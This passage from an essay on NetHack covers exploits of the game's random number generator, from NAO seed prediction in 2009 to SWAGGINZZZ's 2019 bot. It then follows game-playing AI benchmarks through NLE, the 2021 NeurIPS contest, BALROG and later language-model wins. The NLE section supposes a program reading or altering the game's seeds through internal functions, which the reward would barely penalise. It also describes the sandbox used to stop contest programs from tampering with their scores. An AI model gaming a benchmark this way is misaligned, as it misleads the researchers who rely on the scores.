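Once players know the seed, they can also control what happens next. In the toy example, the next rolls are 5, 2, 1, 2, 3 and 6. A player who wants the 6 only has to use up the first five on harmless actions.

A player can use up unwanted random numbers with the same actions that reveal the seed, or by walking into a wall. dwangoAC explains that walking into a wall makes the game generate a random number for wearing away any writing under the hero's feet. Usually there is no writing, so the player sees no result and can't use it to find the seed, but it is a quick way to move through the sequence. Playing offline with special tools, dwangoAC's team could walk into a wall up to 750 times a second.

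Adeon used this kind of control to get wishes from a fountain. O'Donnell (2003), in *Quaffing from and dipping objects in fountains in NetHack 3.4*, gives the normal odds. A drink from an ordinary fountain has a 1/30 chance of summoning a water demon. On the first level, the demon has a 19% chance of being friendly and granting a wish. The chance of a wish from one drink is therefore

1/30 × 19/100 = 19/3,000, or about 1/158.

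Each drink also has a one-in-three chance of drying up the fountain, so a fountain lasts three drinks on average. An honest player on the first level would have to drink more than 50 fountains dry for each wish, and would meet about four hostile demons for every friendly one.

A player who knew the seed could skip random numbers until the next drink from a fountain would grant a wish and leave the fountain intact. The chance of that outcome is 19/3,000 × 2/3, or about 1/237. If each position in the sequence counts as a separate try, the player has to discard a couple of hundred numbers per wish on average. No turns pass while this happens, so the hero is in no danger.

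NetHackWiki links to recordings of Adeon's games on NAO from 28 February 2009 as a demonstration, and describes the supply of wishes as unlimited.

This control extends to levels as well as wishes, because NetHack creates most levels when the hero first arrives. A player who discards numbers before taking the stairs can choose what the next level contains. dwangoAC and colleagues did this in an offline game of 3.4.3, with tools that let them undo any move. They picked a starting second that gave the shortest possible dungeon, with 45 levels. On turn 17 they used a wall to ensure that the next level had a large ring shop with all the rings they needed. They ascended in 2,071 turns, when the record for unassisted players was 2,130, although they were trying to save keystrokes rather than turns. On a server they could not have undone their mistakes, but they could have rehearsed in much the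 same way on a twin at home.

### Reseeding on NAO

Sartak proposed replacing the seed during the game, for example after every 100 random numbers, so that players would not have time to work it out. The new seeds had to be truly random, because a player could predict seeds that came from another pseudorandom generator with the same weakness. In an update dated 3 March, one day after the post, Sartak noted that paxed had added reseeding to NAO.

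According to NetHackWiki, NAO stopped using the clock to set the seed after Adeon's exploit, but Sartak describes Adeon as getting around that change. Sartak's account is probably right. It dates from the same week, and Adeon would have had little reason to work out the seed from random effects if the starting time were still enough to find it.

| Attack | Effect of a random starting seed | Effect of reseeding during the game |
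|---|---|---|
| Choosing the starting second | Stopped it | Not needed |
| Running a twin at home | Stopped players from finding the seed by the clock | Puts the twin out of step at the next reseed |
| Recovering the seed by observation | Did not stop it | Leaves little time to find and use the seed |

Reseeding every 100 numbers would make a twin almost useless. NetHack uses far more than 100 numbers to shuffle item appearances and build the first level, so no single seed could reproduce even the start of the game.

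Reseeding every 100 numbers would be less effective against Adeon's method. Five slips of the hand use only about ten numbers, which would leave up to 90 predictable ones. NetHack waits for the player's next command, so the player would have plenty of time to search for the seed. A suitable wish comes up only about once in 237 numbers, so most attempts would fail and the player would have to start again with the next seed. That would be tedious for a person, but a program could keep trying. Sartak gave 100 only as an example, and a shorter interval on NAO would have left the player fewer predictable numbers.

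One reader of the blog proposed using ISAAC instead, a generator that is much harder to predict. Another recommended a cryptographically strong generator with a secret seed, because nobody can feasibly work backwards from its output. The seed would also have to be much longer than 32 bits, or a program could still test every possible value. A third wanted all the games on a server to share one generator, which would have made it very hard for a player to keep count because other players would be using up numbers too.

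Sartak rejected the simplest solution, which was to use a truly random number every time, because computers collect true randomness slowly and fifty people playing at once would soon exhaust the supply.

Both of paxed's fixes applied only to NAO's copy of the game. The official 3.4.3 still took its seed from the clock, and the DevTeam did not adopt a stronger generator until 3.6.2, ten years later. By early 2019, NAO was running a version that chose a new seed only when a player started or resumed a game. *SWAGGINZZZ* therefore had enough time to find the seed in a table prepared in advance.

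## SWAGGINZZZ and the seven-minute win, 2019

In 2019 an account called SWAGGINZZZ won its first game of NetHack on NAO in 7 minutes and 15 seconds, taking 2,087 turns in version 3.6.1. Aransentin, Breggan, Hampe and Pellsson had written a bot that knew the server's random seed and could therefore predict every chance event. Their write-up, *SWAGGINZZZ*, explains the method. Players had demonstrated the main techniques in 2009, including finding the seed and getting wishes from a fountain, but had not used them to win.

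SWAGGINZZZ won in 2,087 turns, and few human wins come close. According to NetHackWiki's *Speed ascension*, most players' first wins take between 50,000 and 100,000 turns. Only 1% of the NAO accounts with a win have one below 10,450 turns, five times as long as SWAGGINZZZ took.

The team had wanted one game to rank first on NAO for fewest turns, shortest real time and highest score. They achieved the first two but gave up on the score. The winning game used 90 wishes. For a record score, they would have had to turn the hero into an air elemental, a very fast monster, and make about 2,000 more wishes for stacks of dilithium crystals, a valuable gem. They thought this would be easy but would waste NAO's resources.

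The bot also needed human help, because it could only take over once the hero was standing at an ordinary fountain beside a wall. The person who had to get her there played on a copy of the game at home, where a dead hero could start again from the same seed, while the hero on the server stood still. The fountain they needed was on the second level, and reaching it took about six minutes because of bad luck. The bot then won the game in about one minute.

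So the program played on its own only from the fountain onwards. NetHackWiki lists the game as a tool-assisted speedrun, a fast run in which the player uses software to do what nobody could do by hand. That seems fair, although the software also chose most of the moves.

### The Tourist's starting kit

On their own machines, the team could read the seed from the computer's memory, but on NAO they had to recognise the game from what was on the screen. Comparing maps looked complicated, so they compared the hero's belongings instead.

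They chose the Tourist because an unusual amount of its starting state is random. A Tourist starts with between 1 and 1,000 gold pieces, a stack of darts that varies in size, six food items and a camera with a random number of charges. Attributes such as strength also vary, and the seed determines all of this.

Only about one seed in a thousand gives a Tourist 437 gold pieces at the start, for example, so that amount alone narrows the 4.3 billion seeds to about 4.3 million. The darts, food, camera and attributes narrow them further, and the team found that the whole kit was enough to identify a single game.

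Their first idea was to start NetHack at home with one seed after another until the kit matched, but that would have taken weeks on average, too long for a speed record. Instead, they ran a modified NetHack in advance through every seed for a neutral human female Tourist and turned each kit into a hash, a short code that is always the same for the same kit. They used every computer they had, plus a couple of 72-core machines rented from Amazon.

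The table took up about 100 gigabytes, or roughly 23 bytes per seed. Sorting it by hash took a few hours, but finding a seed was then almost instant. The computer compares the target hash with the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. Halving 4,294,967,296 entries 32 times leaves one, so a search takes at most 32 steps.

Making the table took more computing than a single search would have, because a search can stop when it finds a match. But the team could reuse the table for every new game, which they needed to do because the bot failed many times before it won.

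### How many tries for a wish

The bot got its wishes much as Adeon had in 2009, by using up random numbers until the next drink from the fountain would bring a wish. It used up the numbers by bumping into the wall.

Wishes were slightly rarer here than on the first level, because water demons are more often hostile deeper in the dungeon. By the NetHack Wiki's formula, 18% of them grant a wish on the second level, instead of 19%. The chance that a drink at a given position in the random sequence summons a demon, brings a wish and leaves the fountain intact is therefore

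1/30 × 18/100 × 2/3 = 1/250.

On average, the bot had to try 250 positions for each wish, and about one wish in twenty would take over 750. If all 90 wishes came from the fountain in this way, they needed about 22,500 positions. The 2,000 extra wishes for the high score would have needed another 500,000, and NAO would have had to process a bump for nearly every one. This explains why the team worried about the server.

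Each drink still took one of the hero's moves, but the bumps took none. The search added no turns to the count used for ranking, and a modern computer could do it quickly enough to add almost no real time either.

### Copying the running game

The team built the bot as a modified version of NetHack, so it did not have to read the screen and could access everything in the home copy. They called this "ESP on steroids".

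To look ahead, the bot used a standard Unix operation called fork, which makes a second copy of a running program with the same contents in memory. The original is called the parent and the copy is called the child. The team divided the game into phases, such as getting one wish, and had the bot search for a way through each phase in turn:

1. The parent runs NetHack up to the point where it waits for a key, and then forks.
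2. The child tries to complete the phase.
3. If the child fails, it exits. The parent uses up one random number and forks again.
4. If the child succeeds, it passes its list of moves to the parent, which repeats them and goes on to the next phase.

To get a wish, the child copies drink from a fountain, and most get nothing useful. After about 250 attempts, one gets the wish and still has a fountain. The parent then bumps into the wall the right number of times and drinks once. The failed drinks happened only in copies that no longer exist, so the bumps are their only trace in the real game.

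This made the rules for each phase very simple. The Amulet of Yendor is in a temple called the Sanctum, guarded by a high priest. In this phase the bot mostly made a fixed series of jumps to the altar without reacting to anything on the way, killed the priest with one blow and checked whether the hero had the Amulet. Nearly every attempt failed, but the computer could make a great many, and the server received only the one that worked.

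The hero often came close to death. Human players keep hit points in reserve because the next blow may be a hard one, but the bot had already played through that blow and determined whether the hero would survive it, so it had little need for a reserve.

Splitting the game into phases was essential because it let the bot search for each wish separately. Finding one wish takes about 250 attempts, so finding two separately takes about 500. Finding a single position from which two drinks in a row would both grant wishes would have taken about 250 × 250 = 62,500 attempts. Each further wish would have multiplied that number by 250, and no computer could have found 90 in a row.

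A player who knows the random numbers can wait for an unlikely event, but the event still has to come up within a reasonable time. In a discussion on TASVideos, a site for tool-assisted runs, one contributor considered an extremely lucky crossing of the Plane of Air, one of the last levels of the game, and warned that there might be no seed that produced it, or that reaching it might take decades of walking into walls.

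### What broke the bot

The bot failed whenever the home copy went out of sync with the server's game, and the team had to find out why this kept happening.

Some of the trouble came from the bot's own code. A player putting on a ring must choose a hand, unless the other hand already has a ring. To save work, the team called the NetHack routine that handles this sort of question, but the routine used a random number, and the extra call put the bot's copy of the random number generator out of step with the game's. The team was no longer sure afterwards whether the problem involved rings or armour. This kind of error was so common that they banned calls to existing NetHack functions altogether.

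A replay of a winning game would sometimes fail, then work when the team restarted NetHack and pasted in the same commands. The cause was ant holes, which are rooms full of ants. NetHack chose the ants in these rooms using the time at which the game had started, not the random number generator, so the right seed was not always enough to reproduce a game. If the winning game had included an ant hole, the replay worked only when it was started in the right second out of every three.

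Another difference appeared in the Valley of the Dead, the first level of the underworld. NetHack scatters corpses there and names some of them after people who have played before. NAO had a long list of past players, while the bot always ran in a clean installation with none. With no names to choose from, its copy of the game used one fewer random number than the server.

The Wizard of Yendor, a powerful enemy who lives in a tower near the bottom of the dungeon, caused another kind of failure. The bot turned the hero into a master mind flayer, a monster that can hurt others with a blast of psychic energy, to provoke the Wizard into teleporting out of the tower. This usually worked, but occasionally the Wizard took the damage and stayed put, however often the bot repeated the attack. The Wizard has a low chance of starting the game asleep, and the blast does not wake a sleeping monster. The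 team had assumed that he always starts asleep.

This last bug shows that trying again with different random numbers helps only when a plan has some chance of working. Otherwise, a programmer has to notice the problem and write a better plan. The authors wrote that "even with RNG manipulation", a bot that wins 99% of its games is extremely complicated to write, because so much can go wrong. Their own bot was about 3,000 lines, mostly if-statements, and they thought it was some of the worst code ever written.

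They did not report how often it won. When the two copies fell out of sync, they saved and abandoned the game on NAO and started another under a new name, so that people in the NetHack chat channel would not become suspicious. They joked that good names became hard to find after a while. The seven-minute win was the best result of an unknown number of attempts. It proves that the method could win, but Tariru, who won 61 games in a row, was almost certainly far more reliable.

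### The tool-assisted run of 2,071 turns

The offline assisted run of NetHack 3.4.3 by dwangoAC and colleagues won in 2,071 turns, 16 fewer than SWAGGINZZZ. They planned the game by hand, used programs to search for the random outcomes they wanted, and drew on more than five years of preparation.

In that run, the team planned around bad outcomes as well as good ones. On turn 14 the hero prayed, far too early for the prayer to succeed. The angry god responded by cursing the hero's belongings, and the team arranged for the curse to fall only on a scroll of teleportation, because a cursed one moves whoever reads it to another level. On turn 68 the hero read it and went from the second level to the twenty-sixth, just below the castle. The hero then turned into a xorn, which can walk through walls, to get the castle's wand of wishing.

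The two turn counts may be close because of a "turn 2000 barrier" that dwangoAC mentions. The barrier meant that a long walk to an early ring shop added nothing to the final total. The planners had also drawn up routes just above it, at 2,015 and 2,003 turns. If the same barrier applied in 3.6.1, SWAGGINZZZ finished within 87 turns of the minimum and the offline run within 71.

The offline team chose their own seed and could take as long as they liked over each move, but their finished list of commands worked only for that one game. SWAGGINZZZ had to find a route through an unfamiliar dungeon, on whatever seed NAO assigned, while the server's clock was running. It was therefore the more general program, though its route was slightly longer.

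Knowing the seed can save a lot of time. According to NetHackWiki, a player called nht won the variant UnNetHack in 363 turns and 16 seconds, using a seed fixed in advance and a known bug.

### Why NAO's reseeding did not stop the run

After the 2009 attacks, NAO began taking its seeds from an unpredictable source and replacing them during the game, but neither measure stopped SWAGGINZZZ.

NAO's unpredictable source of seeds did not protect the game. The team's table contained all 4.3 billion possible seeds, so they did not need to guess which one would be used.

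Reseeding during the game would have stopped the bot, but NAO's copy of 3.6.1 apparently did not reseed. NetHackWiki describes the periodic reseeding under version 3.4.3 and treats the 2019 run separately. Most likely, the administrators had added reseeding to their own copy of 3.4.3 and nobody carried it over to 3.6.1.

The win is strong evidence that NAO did not periodically reseed its random-number generator, because a single reseed would have put the home copy out of sync with the server. The wishes alone probably used more than 22,500 random numbers. If NAO had reseeded after every 100, as the TAEB developers had once suggested, it would have done so more than 200 times before the hero finished wishing.

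Loading a saved game gave it a new seed, which ruled out the team's first plan. They had meant to start a game on NAO, find its seed, save, and spend as long as they liked perfecting the win at home. Because they had to finish in one sitting, they wrote a bot that could find its own way to a win instead of preparing a route for one particular game.

### What version 3.6.2 changed

NetHack 3.6.2 came out in May 2019. Debian's *fixes36.2*, a copy of the developers' list of changes, contains three entries that affect this kind of bot.

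The first is a new random number generator, ISAAC64. Earlier versions used whatever generator the operating system provided. Debian's *rand-isaac.c*, a separate implementation, describes ISAAC64 as one of Bob Jenkins's cryptographic random number generators.

The second entry gives the game and the display separate random-number generators. NetHack uses random numbers both for events, such as whether a blow hits, and for things that only affect the screen, such as the imaginary monsters a hallucinating hero sees. If both uses draw on one sequence, a player can learn about the next blow by watching the screen, or use up unwanted numbers by making the program redraw it. With separate generators, a player can no longer use the display to predict or change what happens in the game.

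The third change is to engravings. In earlier versions, walking into a wall used up a random number, which the program used for wearing away any writing on the floor. Version 3.6.2 smudges an engraving only after a successful move, so bumping into a wall should no longer use up that number. A new bot would need some other free action to move through the sequence, or would have to use turns to do it.

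The new generator alone would not have defeated the seed table, because running the game forwards from every seed works with any generator. If 3.6.2 had combined ISAAC64 with a 32-bit seed, the team could have made a new table of the same size and continued using the method.

What matters is the number of possible seeds. The ISAAC64 routine accepts seeds of different lengths, so the choice is up to the program that uses it, and the developers' list does not give a length. The effect of each extra bit is easy to calculate, because it doubles the number of seeds and so the size of the table. At 23 bytes per seed, the table would grow as follows:

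| Length of seed | Possible seeds | Size of table | Steps to search it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 100 gigabytes | 32 |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 26 terabytes | 40 |
| 48 bits | 281 trillion | 6.6 petabytes | 48 |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 430 exabytes | 64 |

A 40-bit seed would have made the table expensive and inconvenient for four hobbyists to build. With a 64-bit seed, searching the table would take only 64 steps, but nobody could build it. It would take up 430 exabytes, or 430 billion gigabytes. If the original table took one day to compute, the 64-bit table would take the same machines nearly 12 million years.

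With so many seeds, the Tourist's kit might also no longer be enough to identify the right one. The new table would have 4.3 billion seeds for each one in the old table. Many of them would probably give the hero the same gold, darts and food, so the team would have to watch more of the game to tell which seed they had.

Reseeding during play would add further protection, since a player who learned the seed could use it only until the next change. The developers' list does not mention when 3.6.2 reseeds, if it does. None of these measures protects a game on the player's own computer, where a program can read the generator's state from memory, so offline tool-assisted runs remain possible whatever generator the game uses.

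### Did the run prompt the change?

The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the developers changed the generator because of SWAGGINZZZ. The run exposed a weakness on the best-known public server, and the next official release fixed it. The change to engravings is also consistent with this explanation, since it removed the action the bot had used to control its luck.

However, the developers do not give this as their reason. The change list records the new generator in one line, without explanation. The engraving change is listed among several hundred ordinary fixes, and it also means that engravings can smudge on both the square the hero leaves and the one the hero enters. The developers may simply have wanted engravings to wear away more sensibly.

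The NetHack DevTeam did not mention the run or the new generator in its release announcement. The developers had meant 3.6.1 to be the last release in the series unless a major problem came up, but they wrote that they changed their minds because there had been "enough things happening", which they did not list. Their examples of changes are mostly small corrections, such as adding a missing noise when lightning strikes from the hammer Mjollnir.

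They also had older reasons to act, since readers of the TAEB blog had discussed the weakness, and ISAAC as a fix, ten years earlier. SWAGGINZZZ may well have finally persuaded them, but the only evidence for that is the order of events.

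## NetHack as an AI benchmark without the old exploits, 2020–2026

In 2020, Küttler and colleagues built the NetHack Learning Environment (NLE) on NetHack 3.6.6, which the DevTeam had released ten months after 3.6.2. NLE lets a program play very large numbers of games quickly. They designed it for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The DevTeam had already removed the benefit of pudding farming and replaced the random number generator whose output SWAGGINZZZ had predicted, so a program would have to win on 3.6.6 without these exploits.

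### The rules of the NetHack Learning Environment

NLE's designers considered exploits when deciding how to use the game. An earlier research interface, gym_nethack, ran a heavily modified NetHack 3.6.0 without boulders, traps, locked doors or the need to identify items. Küttler and colleagues objected that such changes tie an interface to one version, and that older versions tend to contain well-documented exploits that a learning program might discover. NLE keeps the game's rules unchanged, but adds control over the random number generator and passes the map, the hero's statistics and the inventory to the playing program as numbers.

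A program solves a single game by ascending, but the designers require more for solving NLE as a whole. The program must ascend ten times in a row, without retries, on seeds it has not seen before and with a random role, race, alignment and gender. A program that wins half its games has about one chance in a thousand of winning ten in a row. It would need to win about 93% of its games to have an even chance.

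The random character alone would have stopped SWAGGINZZZ, because that bot's table of seeds covered only neutral human female Tourists. The designers also banned manipulating the random number generator during a test, and the paper cites SWAGGINZZZ as an example. They banned reloading a saved game after a mistake during a test too, but set no limits on what a program does in training.

Researchers who publish a result must state the character, the game options, the actions the program could take, any action sequences a person wrote in advance, and the number of seeds used in training. They must also report the average score over 1,000 games on new seeds.

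The designers showed why the seeds have to be new. They trained programs on limited sets of seeds and tested them on 100 others. Programs trained on only a few seeds did well on those and poorly on the test seeds, and the gap was narrow only with at least 1,000 training seeds. A program that practises on only a few dungeons can rely on memory.

The benchmark creators' own trained programs were far from winning NetHack. After a billion training steps, the monk averaged 748 points, the valkyrie 573, the wizard 314 and the tourist 11.

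### Who controls the seed

NAO's administrators tried to keep players from learning the seed, but in NLE the researcher sets it, which makes experiments repeatable. A code contribution by StephenOman adds an optional setting to NLE's seed function, called lgen, that fixes the dungeon's layout while leaving the rest of the game to chance.

When a game starts, NLE creates a second random number generator from the lgen seed. NLE uses this generator while NetHack builds a level and the ordinary one the rest of the time. Two games with the same lgen seed therefore have the staircase in the same place, but a jackal that misses the hero in one game may bite in the other. A researcher can run the same dungeon many times and see how much the results depend on luck in combat.

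The swap also stops a player from discarding random numbers to choose the next level's layout, because the layout now comes from a separate sequence.

However, NLE makes another kind of manipulation very easy. Its low-level code includes functions that return the game's current seeds and can change them. A program that called these functions would immediately get the information that SWAGGINZZZ's team needed a 100-gigabyte table to find. It could then run an identical copy of the game.

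Küttler and colleagues wrote that the SWAGGINZZZ manipulations "are no longer possible". That may be true for someone who sees only the screen, but tests in NLE are protected by a rule against manipulation, which somebody has to enforce. The reward system would not prevent manipulation. NLE's training tasks subtract 0.001 from the reward for any action that takes no game time, such as walking into a wall. SWAGGINZZZ had to walk into a wall about 250 times for each wish, so it would have lost only a quarter of a point per wish.

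### The 2021 NetHack Challenge

The first large test under these conditions was a contest at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) report in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* that it ran for 144 days and drew 483 entrants and 631 submissions. Entrants could train a neural program, write a symbolic bot or combine the two, and prizes for both neural and symbolic entries encouraged a direct comparison. The contest used NetHack 3.6.6 and made every program play a rotating set of characters.

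To enforce the rules, the organisers ran each entrant's program in a sealed container on a rented server, and ran NetHack and the scoring code in another on a different type of machine. Only the game's observations and the program's actions passed between them, so a program could not read the seed from memory or edit its own score.

In the first phase, each submission had two hours to play 512 games. The best entries went on to a final in which each team could submit three versions, and each version played 4,096 games over about a day. With that many games, luck has very little effect on the ranking. The organisers ranked programs by number of ascensions, then median score, then mean score.

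No program came near an ascension, so every entry tied at zero on the first criterion and the median score decided the contest. Symbolic bots took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median of about 5,300 points, nearly three times that of the best neural entry, RAPH. RAPH was itself a hybrid, with mostly hand-written behaviour and a neural network trained only for fighting.

Trained programs had still improved a great deal. The organisers put the gain in median score at almost fivefold over the 2020 baseline.

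| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Median human game on NAO, 2009–2020 | 836 |
| NLE's trained monk in 2020, average | 748 |
| AutoAscend, median over all characters | about 5,300 |
| Lowest possible winning score | 12,200 |
| AutoAscend's best 5% of Valkyrie games | over 30,000 |
| Average winning human game | 6.98 million |

AutoAscend scores well above the median human game, but that comparison overstates its skill because many of those games were half-hearted. The average score for winning games, which the organisers took from a sample of 20,000 human ascensions, is about 1,300 times AutoAscend's median.

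AutoAscend reached nearly half of 12,200 points, but this does not measure how close it was to winning. Only players who deliberately avoid points win with as few as 12,200, and a program can pass that score by killing many monsters near the top of the dungeon without getting any closer to the Amulet. About one in twenty of AutoAscend's Valkyries scored over 30,000, close to the score of Planar's best game in 2009, which ended with a death in Sokoban.

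### How AutoAscend played

AutoAscend followed the same general plan as TAEB and BotHack, with one part of the code reading the game and another deciding what to do. The first part kept a record of every level the hero had visited, the contents of bags, shop prices and the age of corpses. The second consisted of strategies, such as exploring a level or solving Sokoban, that could interrupt each other. Combat interrupted exploration if a monster appeared, and emergency healing interrupted combat if the hero was badly hurt.

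In a fight, the bot chose among 34 actions. It could move, strike, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions, write Elbereth, or wait. A formula scored each action, and the bot took the one with the highest score.

The paper reports that three rules for managing hunger made a large difference, especially for characters who are not natural fighters. The bot ate fresh, safe corpses until it was full. If there were none and it was hungry, it ate food from its pack. As a last resort, it prayed when fainting, but never within 500 turns of its previous prayer.

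In 2021, only about one in twenty of AutoAscend's Valkyries reached level 10, even though the Valkyrie is one of the easiest characters to play. BotHack appears to have got further, since it regularly reached the castle before farming any puddings.

The weaker Elbereth in 3.6.0 probably contributed to the difference. BotHack had relied on it heavily, while RAPH's trained fighter wrote it in only 0.3% of its steps. But the developers of BotHack and AutoAscend also had different goals. krajj7 wanted BotHack to win, could choose its character and measured progress by its best games. AutoAscend's developers had a few months to raise a median across all thirteen roles. Nobody has run BotHack in NLE or AutoAscend on 3.4.3, so it is unknown how much of the difference the fixes caused.

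### Scoring well without going down

Some improvements raise a program's median score, while others leave it unchanged. Suppose a program plays five games and scores 500, 1,500, 5,000, 9,000 and 30,000, for a median of 5,000. If the best game improves from 30,000 to a million, the median stays the same. If the second-worst improves from 1,500 to 5,200, the median rises to 5,200. A team that wanted to move up the table therefore had much more reason to work on its weak characters than to push a strong one deeper into the dungeon.

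Some entrants responded to this by keeping the hero on the first levels, where a frail Tourist or Healer can collect points without meeting anything very dangerous. The hero could still starve, because the food on a few levels runs out. Hambro and colleagues think this helps explain why so many heroes in the final died after fainting from hunger.

Other programs ended a game once the score passed a certain value. The organisers say this was to save time, not to avoid losing points. Playing 4,096 games in a day, one after another, leaves about 21 seconds for each. Once a game's score is well above the median, more points can't raise the median, so ending the game leaves more time for the others.

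The organisers saw signs of early stopping in RAPH and in the second-placed symbolic bot. RAPH also seems to have stayed mostly on the first level, as did the third-placed neural entry.

This is specification gaming, although the entrants devised it, not their programs. The organisers wanted programs that could win NetHack but ranked them by median score, so the entrants wrote programs to raise the median. This required no bug and broke no rule. Like eit_brad's pasted commands, it exploited a contest's scoring.

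These tactics probably did not change who won, since the organisers do not name AutoAscend among the entries that used them. But they made the rest of the rankings less informative. A cautious program that never left the first level might have the same median score as a bolder one that had learned to survive on the fifth, even though the bolder one is much closer to being able to win the game.

The organisers acknowledged that many teams had "optimised in-game score at the expense of progressing into the dungeon". They suggested that future contests give credit for particular achievements along the way, as the Junethack tournament does with trophies.

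### BALROG's measure of progress

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a set of six games for testing language models, uses a different replacement for the score in NetHack, its hardest game. The designers thought NetHack's points did not reflect real progress, so they used the records of human games in *Dungeons and Data* to estimate how close a player is to winning.

The calculation has three steps:

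1. For each dungeon level, work out what share of the human games that reached it ended in ascension.
2. Do the same for each experience level, the hero's personal rank, which rises with kills from 1 to 30.
3. Look up both shares for the levels the program reached, and take the larger.

As a formula,

progress = max[P(win | dungeon level reached), P(win | experience level reached)].

The designers set level 1 at 0% on both scales and an ascension at 100%.

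Suppose, using invented numbers, that 300 of the 10,000 human games that reached dungeon level 8 ended in a win, as did 500 of the 10,000 that reached experience level 9. A program that reached both levels would get the larger of 3% and 5%, which is 5%. A progress score of 5% means that one in twenty of the human games that got that far ended in a win, not that the program has covered a twentieth of the dungeon.

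This scoring addresses most of what entrants did in 2021. A program that never leaves the first level gets no credit for depth, and one that stops early earns no further credit. Gold does not count. A program can still earn credit near the surface by killing monsters to raise the hero's experience level, but the danger there limits how far this can go.

The new measure has its own weakness, because it can overrate a program that reaches a level in worse condition than a person would. People who reach dungeon level 10 have usually collected armour and gained experience on the way. A program could run down every staircase with a beginner's hero, die on level 10 and receive the same credit, despite having almost no chance of winning. Taking the larger of the two shares makes this worse, because a high dungeon level then hides a low experience level. A single lucky item, such as the cursed scroll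 in dwangoAC's assisted run, can also earn a program undeserved credit.

If the designers had used the smaller share instead, a program would have needed both depth and strength to score well, but players who descend early on purpose would have scored poorly. The choice hardly mattered for the language models of 2024, because they did not get deep enough for diving to be the problem.

Paglieri and colleagues ran each model on five games of NetHack, while each final entry in 2021 played 4,096. Epoch AI's summary of the method, *BALROG*, gives a range of 5 to 25 runs per task. With so few games, one deep fall through a trap door can noticeably raise a model's average.

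### Language models in the dungeon

Language models had an advantage over earlier trained programs in NetHack because their training text included material about the game. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) describes NetPlay, an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and was inspired by AutoAscend.

BALROG gave the models much less help. At each step, a model received a description of the surroundings, a map in text characters and the last 16 observations, then named its next action. If it named an impossible action, the program returned an error message and carried out a default action.

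OpenAI's o1-preview did best of the thirteen models, with average progress of 1.57%, and seven scored zero. In the best single game, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also received pictures of the map, reached dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. In 2024 the strongest NetHack program was still a symbolic bot.

GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, even though it correctly identified the danger when the researchers asked about it. They called this a "knowing-doing gap", and it was a bigger problem than ignorance. Earlier bot-writers had almost the opposite difficulty. Planar lacked a rule about cockatrice corpses, which a programmer could have added in a few lines.

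By early 2026 language models had improved but were still far from reaching the Amulet. The best model in one test, GPT-5.2, reached dungeon level 10 and scored 12.56% progress. On BALROG's scale, this score means that people who get that far win about one game in eight.

### The first win by a language model

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ascended on 21 September 2026. Kenny (2026) describes the game in *An LLM Beat NetHack* and believes it was the first recorded ascension by a language-model agent. Astra played a dwarven Valkyrie called CodexDelver on the public server Hardfought and won in 37,140 turns, fewer than most people need for a first win.

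The game was NetHack 3.6.7, a later release than the one in NLE, so it had the fixes for pudding farming and predictable random numbers. A newer version, 5.0.0, had come out in May.

Kenny had been trying to get language models to play NetHack for some time. In January he built a harness (the software that connects a model to the game) and tried several models with it, but they struggled. Kenny was then convinced that the way to win was to handcraft a perfect harness. Astra eventually wrote its own harness, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code.

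Astra's harness gave it the terminal's text with some added structure. Astra could send several actions at once, with checks to stop it from blindly repeating an action while the hero was in trouble. It left tedious work to helper programs and kept its notes in files, so it did not need one very long conversation for the whole game.

These features address long-standing problems for NetHack bots. Pudding farmers had also needed a way to interrupt long lists of pasted commands, and BALROG's models, which saw only 16 past observations, could not have kept track of a game lasting tens of thousands of turns. Part of the improvement since 2024 therefore came from the software around the model. But the model wrote that software, so it makes little sense to credit anyone else for it.

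Astra also had reference material available while it played, including NetHack's source code. Serious human players use the source too, and the organisers of the 2021 contest had suggested encouraging this in future. Some readers may still feel that it spoils the result, since a player with the source can look up exactly what an unfamiliar action will do. A player can learn the rules and the odds from the source, but not the result of the next roll, which SWAGGINZZZ knew.

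Hardfought keeps its own log of the game, so the evidence does not rest on Kenny's word alone.

A more serious question is whether Astra was lucky. It won on its third attempt and, according to Kenny, came close on its first. The average player on NAO wins just under 1% of games, and so would have about a 3% chance of winning at least one of three. Astra was therefore very probably much better than average. Three games are too few to show how much better, since one win in three is compatible with a true success rate of almost anything between 1% and 90%.

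### A search that wins on most seeds

Two months later, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) reported in *Beating the frontier on NetHack* on a tool for finding faults in software, sold by their employer, Antithesis. They say the tool can find a winning path within five minutes on nearly 80% of NetHack seeds. When it succeeds, it typically takes less than two minutes.

They dismiss earlier wins by bots and AI models, including Astra's, as narrow escapes that relied on lucky seeds and beginner-friendly roles. They write that no earlier system could win quickly and repeatedly with any type of character. The point about roles is fair, since Astra played a Valkyrie. The point about seeds is harder to accept for SWAGGINZZZ, which took whatever seed NAO gave it and then manipulated the game's random numbers.

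The company's tool also produces favorable luck, by exploring many possible continuations of a game and keeping the promising ones. It can do this because the engineers built a system that makes a program behave in exactly the same way whenever it receives the same input. The tool grew out of fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of different inputs to see which ones break it. A person or an AI agent describes part of a plan, and the search fills in the rest.

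A search like this only has to find one continuation of a dangerous fight in which the hero lives, so the first attempt can fail. SWAGGINZZZ worked on the same principle, but it had to match a live game on someone else's server, while the company runs the whole game itself.

Going back to an earlier point after a bad outcome is legitimate for the company's purpose. A software tester wants to know whether some sequence of inputs leads to a rare state, and winning NetHack is a very rare one. The method would not count under NLE's rules, because it is the same as reloading a saved game.

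Küttler and colleagues had partly foreseen the issue. They discussed Go-Explore, a program that did very well on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* by returning to places it had already reached and exploring from there. This worked because the Atari game always responded in the same way. They expected NetHack's random dungeons to defeat such methods, since a player almost never meets the same situation twice. But whoever controls the seed can make the game repeatable, and the company's result shows how much easier NetHack then becomes.

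The reported 80% is therefore the share of dungeons in which the search found at least one way to win in five minutes, which is different from a win rate on a public server. A patient human player with unlimited retries on the same seed might also do very well.

### The forecast of 2020

Küttler and colleagues believed that ten ascensions in a row were out of reach for machine learning in the foreseeable future, and they thought it very unlikely that a hand-crafted bot would ever manage it.

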